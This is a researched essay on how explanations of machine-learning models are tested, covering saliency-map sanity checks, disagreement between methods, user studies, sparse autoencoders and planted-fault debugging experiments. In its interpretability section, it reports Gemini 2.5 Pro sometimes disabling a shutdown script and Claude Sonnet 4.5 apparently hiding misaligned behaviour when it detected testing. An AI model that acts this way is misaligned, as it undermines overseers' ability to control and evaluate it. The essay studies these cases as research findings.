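Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies a measure of each pixel's influence by the pixel's own value, so the original picture shows through. After the researchers randomised many of the model's layers, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but its plus and minus signs, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, no longer matched those in the original map. An edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using any model, produces similar pictures. Someone who judges a map by whether it highlights the bird might accept the original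 map, the randomised model's map and the edge detector's picture.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that sanity check results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, maps for very different networks may all highlight it. The researchers put more than one object in each image and trained networks to label only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its map for a random network looked clearly different. So a method that fails the original test may still be informative in other settings.

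These results also affect how much weight to give the horse heatmaps, which came from layer-wise relevance propagation. Adebayo and colleagues note that for a common type of network, one version of this method is equivalent to multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed the source tag's effect by editing the images, so the evidence for it does not depend on the heatmaps alone.

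People who try a second explanation method often get a different answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy raise the chance of a loan refusal in one explanation and lower it in another.

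The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. Agreement was worse on text. Among the 11 words that each method rated most important in a news item, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% in the same position. On images, agreement ranged from a rank correlation of 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, to 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, which both score whole regions of a picture.

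Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, just as SHAP's numbers change with the reference point. For the refused applicant's income, SHAP gave −2, but a gradient method would give +2 because more income raises the score. Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, participants either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

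*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Users would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model.

Tools for looking inside language models can mislead in a similar way. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that activity in parts of its brain seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested so many points in the brain that some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI, in which probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

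In one of the paper's new experiments, the researchers trained probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even a random network turns different words into different patterns of numbers, and a probe can learn for itself which patterns go with bad reviews. Doing better than guessing therefore doesn't show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, though many people would take it as evidence of that.

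This check takes little work. Researchers count the random networks that score at least as well as the real one, add one, and divide by the number of random networks plus one. If they try 20 random networks and none does as well, the result is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance. Some findings pass the check, including probes for parts of speech in BERT's middle layers and probes for the location of named places in the last layers of a small model called Pythia. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing these tools' results with those from random networks rather than giving up on the tools.

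Several incompatible explanations can also fit the same trained network. Suppose a model's output is on whenever either of two components is on, and both components copy the input. A researcher who disables the second component finds that the first is enough to produce the behaviour, and may report that the first is the whole mechanism. Another researcher could make the same claim about the second. Forcing either component on while the input is off would turn the output on, showing that both matter, but in a large network researchers don't know in advance which components to test this way.

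### How rarely researchers have tested explanations on people

Few researchers have checked whether their explanations help anybody. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people. The team read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had carried out such an evaluation.

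The true share is probably higher. The search terms included phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user test" but omitted "user study", a very common term. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten studies, the share would be only 7%. Some of the papers may also be about developer tools or mathematics and make no claim about ordinary users.

This criticism also applies to advocates of readable models. Suh and colleagues found that some papers omitted a human evaluation on the grounds that the model was explainable by design.

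When researchers did involve people, their tests were often weak. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. Several studies relied on two or three experts, and 13 did not report how many people took part.

Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. This suggests that Suh and colleagues missed many, although 607 would still be only about 3% of 18,254. Most of the studies had participants or tasks unlike those in real use, and most lacked a baseline or a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model. Without a placebo, a researcher can't tell whether participants learned something from the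 explanation or were just reassured by having one.

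## The case for judging explanations by what they change

A placebo can show whether an explanation's content matters, but not whether the explanation was worth having. Some researchers therefore want a stricter test. They hold that an explanation has value only for a stated task, and that it must beat the best simple alternative on that task, such as the model's output alone, a search tool or a basic classifier. Unlike supporters of outcome testing, who ask whether the model works, they want to know whether people do better with the explanation than without it.

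### What an explanation could be worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put this view into the terms of decision theory. They ask researchers to specify the choices open to a person, the facts the person is unsure about, and a payoff for each combination. Any piece of information then has a value:

value of information = best expected payoff with it − best expected payoff without it

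Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender 10, a default costs 30, a refusal earns nothing, and 80% of applicants repay. A loan officer who knows only this should approve everyone, which earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per applicant. A model then sorts the applicants into two equal groups, in which 95% and 65% repay. Approving the safer group earns 8 per applicant, but approving the riskier group would lose 4 per applicant, so the officer should refuse that group. The average across all applicants rises to 4, so the model's output is worth 2 per applicant.

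By the same calculation, an explanation from a method such as SHAP or LIME has zero value to an ideal loan officer. These methods compute the explanation from the application and the model's output. The ideal officer already has both and knows how often each combination ends in repayment, so the explanation cannot change the estimated chance of repayment or the best decision. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation computed this way. They also show that even the model's prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs.

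Real loan officers may have two minutes for a file with a hundred entries, or may not know which entries predict default. An explanation can save them effort or supply knowledge they lack. Jessica Hullman, in the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, describes how people can compare the model's use of the inputs with their own understanding of the problem. An explanation can also give direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

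The ideal officer still provides a useful upper limit on what explanations can add. If the applications contain no information about repayment beyond what the two groups reveal, an officer who approves everyone can gain at most 2 per applicant from any explanation. Guo and colleagues propose calculating this limit before recruiting participants, by comparing an ideal reasoner who has the inputs with one who knows only the base rates. The limit is the same for every explanation method. If it is low, the task is a poor place to test explanations, but a high limit doesn't show that any particular explanation will help. The next step is to collect people's unaided decisions and estimate how much useful information they leave unused, before running an experiment in which only some people get the explanation.

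Guo and colleagues applied this calculation to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available information, leaving plenty of room to improve. Highlighting the words that LIME rated important raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people had not already picked up, and accuracy barely changed. The calculation would have predicted this, although Guo and colleagues made it after the results were known.

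The test depends on getting the payoffs right. A reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure. The officer might approve the loan on principle, which would count as a worse decision if the payoff included only repayment. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases like this, where the explanation reveals that the specified goal was wrong.

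### Fraud analysts and paper matching

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes two projects that compared explanations with simpler help on specific tasks. In one, professional fraud analysts reviewed real purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model scores each purchase for risk, and software approves the safest and rejects the riskiest. Analysts review most of the rest.

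In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), three analysts reviewed 500 transactions under each of seven conditions. They could approve a purchase, decline it or refer it to a senior colleague. The main measure was the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Missing a fraud cost three times the purchase price, and blocking a genuine customer cost 0.8 times.

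| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average seconds, adding 600 per referral |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 |

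The score alone made the analysts much faster. None of the three real explanation methods significantly changed the revenue lost, and together they slowed the analysts down. Yet the analysts felt better informed with explanations. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. They were less confident when the explanations listed random or irrelevant features, so they could tell good explanations from bad ones, but this did not improve their decisions.

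The study had only three analysts, and since about 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, each condition included only about 75 frauds. It could easily have missed a modest benefit, though it gives better evidence against a large one. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation, so some of the delay may have come from getting used to a new display.

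An earlier experiment with the same analysts reached the opposite conclusion. Jesus and colleagues, in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), found that the model's score made analysts faster but much less accurate, and that explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. But half the transactions in that study were fraudulent, the analysts could not refer a case, and the researchers counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions at once, so it is unclear which change made the difference. Still, the two studies show that a benefit measured on a simplified version of a task may not carry over to the real one.

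The other project concerned peer review, where the organisers of a scientific conference match each submitted paper to reviewers who know the subject. A model rates how similar the paper is to each reviewer's past work, and a person makes the final choice. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) worked with an expert on peer review to design a substitute task, which they tested on 271 online workers rather than conference organisers. The workers read a short summary and had up to three minutes to pick which of three news articles it came from. All of them saw the model's similarity scores, and some also saw highlighted text.

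On the hard questions, the three articles covered the same topic and differed only in details. Workers who saw only the scores chose correctly 46.6% of the time. Those who saw SHAP highlights, which showed the words that had raised or lowered each score, chose correctly 35.2% of the time. Workers did best, at 58.6%, with a tool that highlighted the sentences most similar to each sentence of the summary. This tool also reduced the average time from 41.7 seconds to 32.9. In every group that saw highlights, most workers said the highlights were helpful.

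The model's poor performance helps explain why SHAP failed. On the hard questions, the model's highest-scoring article was the right one only a third of the time, no better than guessing among three. SHAP drew attention to the words behind a score that was useless for these questions. The winning tool told people about the documents, which was what they needed to know, and did not explain the model at all. Kim and colleagues had designed it for this task, which gave it an advantage over a general-purpose method, but Chen and Talwalkar see this as a reason to build tools for particular tasks.

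Experiments with professionals are slow and expensive, so Chen and Talwalkar suggest screening explanations with simulated users first. Researchers train a model on everything a person would see, including the explanation, and check how well it predicts the right answer. In the fraud case, the simulation also gave a negative result. Guo and colleagues warn, however, that the information an explanation contains doesn't fully measure its potential, because an explanation with little information of its own may still help people use the information they already have.

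### A field with many methods and few tests

Explanations often lose to simpler help, but researchers don't seem to test for this routinely. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. Rudin is one of the paper's ten authors, though most of it concerns post-hoc explanations rather than the readable models she recommends.

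The team used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The team found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve and only 11% included a user study. Fifty-six percent claimed to test faithfulness. These figures are approximate, because the team checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

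They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. About 44% did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good. Still, about three quarters said explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. The survey was small and probably attracted enthusiasts, and the fraud analysts' confidence is another reason not to rely on such reports. But people may have benefited in ways nobody measured.

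According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, researchers need to settle four things before others can rely on a method: what it is meant to explain and to whom, which properties the explanation must have, how to test them, and what the user can do with the result. For example, a saliency map may correctly highlight a lesion on a mammogram, but it doesn't help a radiologist who has already found the lesion and needs to decide what to do about it.

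One reply is that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, long before anyone had a good theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that progress in deep learning was easy to measure, because everyone could see the models' predictions improve. Explainability has no such measure, so trial and error may only add to the confusion. They don't want researchers to stop developing explanation methods, and they exempt work on how models function internally if it aims only at scientific understanding.

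### Why DeepMind's team turned to measurable tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team faced the same problem with language models. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features. Nobody has a list of the true features to compare them with, so the team had measured progress mainly by how accurately a few features at a time could reproduce the original activations. It then looked for a practical task on which sparse autoencoders ought to outperform other methods.

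Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported their results in March 2025, chose to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2, a small open model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had not encountered. Some prompts were harmless but looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction. The researchers expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

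The competing method was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the raw activations. It scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, where guessing scores 0.5. A detector that used a single feature could not fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 features did well on the training prompts and on new prompts of the same kind, but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

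This is partly because the autoencoder loses information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar ones. "Harmful intent" also may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might have done worse.

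The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One of its features responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this difference before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the autoencoder. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could uncover such flaws about as well. *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative, although they had wanted the autoencoders to do better.

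Later work also cast doubt on reconstruction, the old measure of progress. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, but would have seemed to work quite well if judged by reconstruction alone, because they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

The DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, and by December it had changed its whole approach. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team has given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a measurable proxy task on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. For example, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would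 have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction to prioritize. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and in the same month it released Gemma Scope 2, which Longterm Wiki describes as an updated collection of sparse autoencoders for other researchers. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them a valuable tool. None of this contradicts the finding that a linear probe is better when researchers already know what they want to detect.

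### The objection that understanding comes first

Critics worry that demanding measurable results will push out research whose value nobody can predict. One reader who replied to Google DeepMind's announcement asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world, and to consider only plans that would work within ten years. Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that efforts to fully understand networks are making plenty of progress, and that such understanding would make it much easier to tell what is going on in a model.

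*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods that look inside a model require more resources than black-box methods, yet researchers judge both by the same results, and so keep the methods that score well whether or not anybody understands the model better. Google DeepMind's own announcement includes an example. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This was very useful and worked better than sparse autoencoders, but the researchers still had only a very incomplete understanding of the model. Google DeepMind classes the work as using a model's internals, not as interpretability.

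The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But they argue that too many researchers already prefer such work, so the next person to join the field will probably do more good with a measurable task. They add that a task can also test understanding. Researchers who think they know why a model behaves a certain way can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the behavior, then try it. The team recommends limiting open-ended exploration, often to about two weeks, and then looking for a prediction or task that could show whether any resulting insight is real.

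Researchers still disagree about how early that check should come. Google DeepMind reports that Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds measurable tasks useful for confirming a result but not much help in reaching one. In a project Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two exploring a chatbot's "assistant" character before they found a direction in the activations that they could test. A two-week limit might have ended that project. DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so most researchers would be unwise to copy it. DeepMind's team met the opposite danger in its own work on sparse autoencoders, where it spent much of a year improving a measure that gave little indication of whether the tool was useful.

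## Whether explanations show developers faults they did not suspect

Engineers are the main users of explanations in practice. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations. Most of them struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and some hoped explanations would help them find the cause. The rest described how their organisations used explanations. A few gave them to loan officers or content moderators, but most gave them to the engineers who check a model before release. Feature attribution was by far the most common kind.

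The interviews don't show whether these engineers found more faults than they would have without explanations. Organisations generally treated expert judgement as the standard, so an engineer would compare an explanation with what a specialist expected and investigate any mismatch. This can uncover a fault nobody suspected, but only if someone happens to examine a case where the explanation looks wrong.

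A developer who already suspects that an X-ray model relies on a hospital tag can pick out tagged X-rays and check whether the saliency maps highlight the tag. A developer without that suspicion might never look at a tagged X-ray. Many well-known successes are closer to the first situation. In the wolf and husky experiment, nearly half the students had named snow as a possible cue before they saw an explanation, and the team that audited the COVID-19 models distrusted them from the start. The source tag on the horse photographs is a better example of discovery, because nobody knew it was there.

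### Planting a fault and looking for it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the two situations separately. They used hand X-rays, from which a model had to judge how mature a child's bones were, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They then added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, only the pre-puberty images had the tag.

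To check that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers took images that lacked the signal and that the model had assigned to other classes. They added the signal and measured the share of images that the model switched to the class that went with it. This share is the spurious score. If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays makes the model label 90 of them pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

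They could then compare the explanations of faulty and normal models. For saliency maps they used a standard index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 means a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one and anything above 0.75 a strong one. They made three comparisons:

- **Detection of a known signal.** The image contains the signal, and the researchers compare the faulty model's map with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
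- **Missed faults.** The image does not contain the signal, and the researchers compare the faulty model's map with the normal model's. A high score is bad, because nothing in the map would alert a developer.
- **False alarms.** The image contains the signal, and the researchers again compare the two models' maps. A high score is bad, because the normal model looks as if it relied on the signal too.

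The scores for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Method | Known signal | Missed faults | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

All four methods highlighted the tag reasonably well when it was in the picture. Guided backpropagation did this best but had the worst scores for missed faults and false alarms. This fits the earlier finding that it produces much the same map for a trained network as for a random one.

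With the other three methods, the maps for the faulty and normal models resembled each other only weakly, but a developer usually couldn't use that difference to find a missed fault. The researchers had both models, whereas a developer usually has only one and can't tell how a normal model's map would look. Even a map that looked odd would not point to a tag that isn't in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the tag or the stripes to someone who didn't know about them.

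Even a developer who knows what to look for can be misled by false alarms. The normal models did not use the tag, but their maps still highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity of these maps to the ideal map of a faulty model was only 0.09 to 0.21 lower than that of the faulty models' own maps. On the dog photographs, there was almost no difference. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't prove that the model depends on the tag, but it is a reason to remove the tag and see whether the output changes.

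The blurred background was harder to detect. Even on images that contained the blur, the faulty models' maps scored only 0.13 to 0.35 against the ideal map. A tag is a small object in one place, so a bright spot on a map can point to it, but a map that highlights part of a background doesn't show that the model is relying on the blur.

Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV, which tests only the concepts a developer supplies, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them, but did poorly on the blur. When they supplied only concepts a radiologist would think of, such as the finger joints and the wrist, statistical tests did not distinguish the faulty models from the normal ones. The other method, which cuts images into segments and proposes concepts itself, isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

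The last kind of explanation ranks training images by how much they influenced an output. When a test image had the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also had it if the model was faulty. A developer who happened to choose such an image might notice this. But a common check on these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class, and this share was higher for faulty models. A developer who relied on this check could trust the faulty model more.

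### Whether people reject a faulty model

The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, who rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images. The median ratings were:

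| What participants saw | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led uninformed participants to reject the faulty model. Among informed participants, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2. Informed participants who saw only predictions still gave it a 4, so a warning without an explanation didn't help.

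But all three explanations lowered the uninformed participants' median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, uninformed participants also rated the normal model higher than the faulty one. Those who saw influential training images gave both models a 3, so this explanation may just have made them warier in general. A rating of 3 might lead a careful team to investigate further, but the experiment did not test this.

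Another reason for caution is that experienced developers might have done better than these participants. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, but 52 of the 200 had no familiarity with machine learning and another 47 had little.

An earlier experiment gave more encouraging results. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of saliency map. With gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background, and 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most testers said the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

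The testers also rated models with three other faults: wrong labels in the training data, weights that a bug had reset, and dog breeds the model had never encountered. They rejected these models more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were wrong, which they could have seen without a map. All the ratings the paper reports come from people who had maps, so it isn't clear how much the maps helped, even with the background fault. The researchers point out that most people can recognise a dog breed. Testers who can't judge the predictions, for example on medical scans, might rely more on the maps.

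The maps would probably not have helped developers find wrong labels anyway. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images in a task of telling birds from dogs. They then compared each mislabelled image's map with the map from a model that had learned the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method, so a developer would have seen little in the maps to mark an image as mislabelled.

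These results could mean that the maps were bad or that people struggle to use any map. Im, Andreas and Zhou investigated this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) by drawing an ideal map themselves. They recruited 43 people with machine-learning experience and showed them two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained one model correctly and the other on mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples and then judged which model was more likely to be right on each of 12 new images. The ideal map followed simple rules, and the difference between the two models' highlights always revealed the answer.

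Participants without maps chose correctly 67.8% of the time. Those who had the ideal map throughout scored 75.6%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. People who saw SmoothGrad maps only while studying the examples scored 80.0%, but those who had them throughout scored 48.9%, and neither result differed significantly from having no map. With only about six people in each of seven groups, the study could have missed even a fairly large benefit. Still, the ideal map always revealed the answer, so it should have brought people close to 100%.

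Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the models differed, which is closer to discovering a fault. Five of the 12 people who saw ideal maps mentioned that one model responded to cars, compared with 1 of the 6 who saw no maps and 3 of the 24 who saw real maps. So the ideal maps may have helped people identify the fault, even if they didn't make much better choices.

In a second task, however, maps seemed to distract people. Participants had to predict whether a model would change its answer when part of an image was blurred. The pattern was simple. If the model had found no train or bus in the original image, blurring did not change its answer. Of the 6 people without maps, 5 described this pattern, compared with 4 of the 12 with ideal maps and 3 of the 24 with real ones. People interpreted even the ideal maps in very different ways. One participant in the first task decided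 that a model was looking for "long horizontal smears".

### Data scientists and engineers with the tools in hand

Besides looking at a map and giving a rating, real developers can explore the data, try several tools and follow up on anything odd. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes how 11 data scientists at a large technology company worked with explanation tools. Each received US census data, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and one of two tools. Six had a readable model of the kind that Caruana, a co-author of this study, had used for pneumonia. The other five used SHAP to explain a more complex model.

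The researchers had first interviewed other data scientists about common problems and then built six of these into the exercise. For one, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. This produced a sharp spike at 38 in the charts. They then asked participants about the relationship between age and income, and counted the problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion. Only 4 of the 11 did. One participant noticed the spike and said "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

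Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, which may overstate how well they spotted faults in the charts. Ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, and eight realised that they could not improve the model by studying explanations of 20 errors. Neither insight required them to spot a fault in a chart. The other four problems were faults in the data, such as the false ages and a category that appeared under several names. Participants found these only 11 times out of a possible 44, although the questions directed them to the relevant features. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

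Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to the content. But they considered the model as ready for use as the other participants did, and few people in either group voiced suspicions. Overall, about two thirds rated the model's readiness highly.

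For each chart, at most 5.6% of people could accurately describe what the scores meant. People with the readable model read its charts more accurately than people with SHAP read theirs, which supports Rudin's preference for readable models. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Neither part of the study included a group without a tool, so the study can't show whether the tools made people miss faults they would otherwise have found.

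Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, had better results with image models. They gave 18 machine-learning practitioners a classifier for ten bird species, having planted several faults in its training images. For example, every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did. Practitioners could examine saliency maps, accuracy figures, a table showing which species the model confused, and a ranked list of the features the model relied on for each species, described in words such as "cactus" or "water".

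Two thirds of the practitioners found faults. On average they identified 3.5 faults along with a sensible way to correct them, and the most successful found seven. Most started with the table of confused species and then used the explanations to work out what had gone wrong, so they were explaining failures they already knew about.

Practitioners were much worse at finding faults that caused no errors. The model correctly identified hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, partly because the pictures contained water. Practitioners did not think to look for correct answers based on faulty reasons until the researchers prompted them. Some found such faults by accident, when they were investigating an error and noticed strange highlights on correctly classified images beside it. Others read through the list of features for the whole dataset and wondered why a bird classifier would need water or branches.

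Unlike single saliency maps, the list of features can reveal a pattern even if the developer doesn't know which image to open. But it takes more work to produce, since people have to name what the maps highlight before a program can count it. None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported using explanations of a whole model in deployed systems, though some had studied them in research.

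The bird study also had no comparison group without explanations, and the researchers spent part of each session discussing four failures with the participant. Some participants drew false conclusions from the explanations. They assumed whatever the model highlighted on a correctly classified image must be relevant, or they settled on a theory after a few pictures. One decided the model relied too much on colour for most species, found pictures that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking for other faults.

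Practitioners may never use such a tool in their ordinary work. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would decide whether an image model was ready for use. The practitioners overlooked some kinds of failure and generally did not use researchers' debugging methods, which most did not know about.

### Grouping errors automatically

A developer can also look for unknown faults without any explanation of how the model works. The traditional method is to look for something the model's mistakes have in common. If a self-driving car's software misses stop signs mostly in snow, someone who looks at enough of the missed signs will probably notice. Several programs now try to speed this up by finding groups of similar images on which the model makes many errors.

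Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) describe one such program, PlaneSpot, in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. It compresses the network's internal representation of each image to two numbers, so that images the network represents similarly end up close together. It adds the model's confidence in the correct answer as a third number, looks for clusters, and ranks each cluster by its error rate multiplied by its number of errors. A cluster of 20 images with 15 errors scores 0.75 × 15 = 11.25, so it ranks above a cluster of 200 images with 30 errors, which scores 0.15 × 30 = 4.5. A person then has to work out what the images in the top clusters have in common.

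PlaneSpot uses the network's internal numbers only to sort images and does not give reasons for an output. The developer doesn't need to guess the fault in advance or label the images as "snowy" or "tagged". But PlaneSpot does need the correct answer for every image to tell which outputs are errors.

To measure how often such programs succeed, Plumb and colleagues generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained models to detect whether a picture contained a square. They deliberately mislabelled certain combinations, such as squares with circles, so that the models were almost always wrong on those and about 99% accurate on everything else. Because the researchers knew every fault, they could calculate what share of the faults a program found and what share of its suggestions were false. Neither rate is known for famous cases such as the horse photographs. For a model trained on ordinary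 photographs, nobody can calculate the exact share of false suggestions without a complete list of the model's faults, which does not exist.

A group of errors is useful only if a person can describe it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 participants groups of photographs that an object-detection model had mostly got wrong. Some groups came from PlaneSpot or a similar program called Domino, and others were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, participants described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each of the 180 descriptions and measured the model's accuracy on them.

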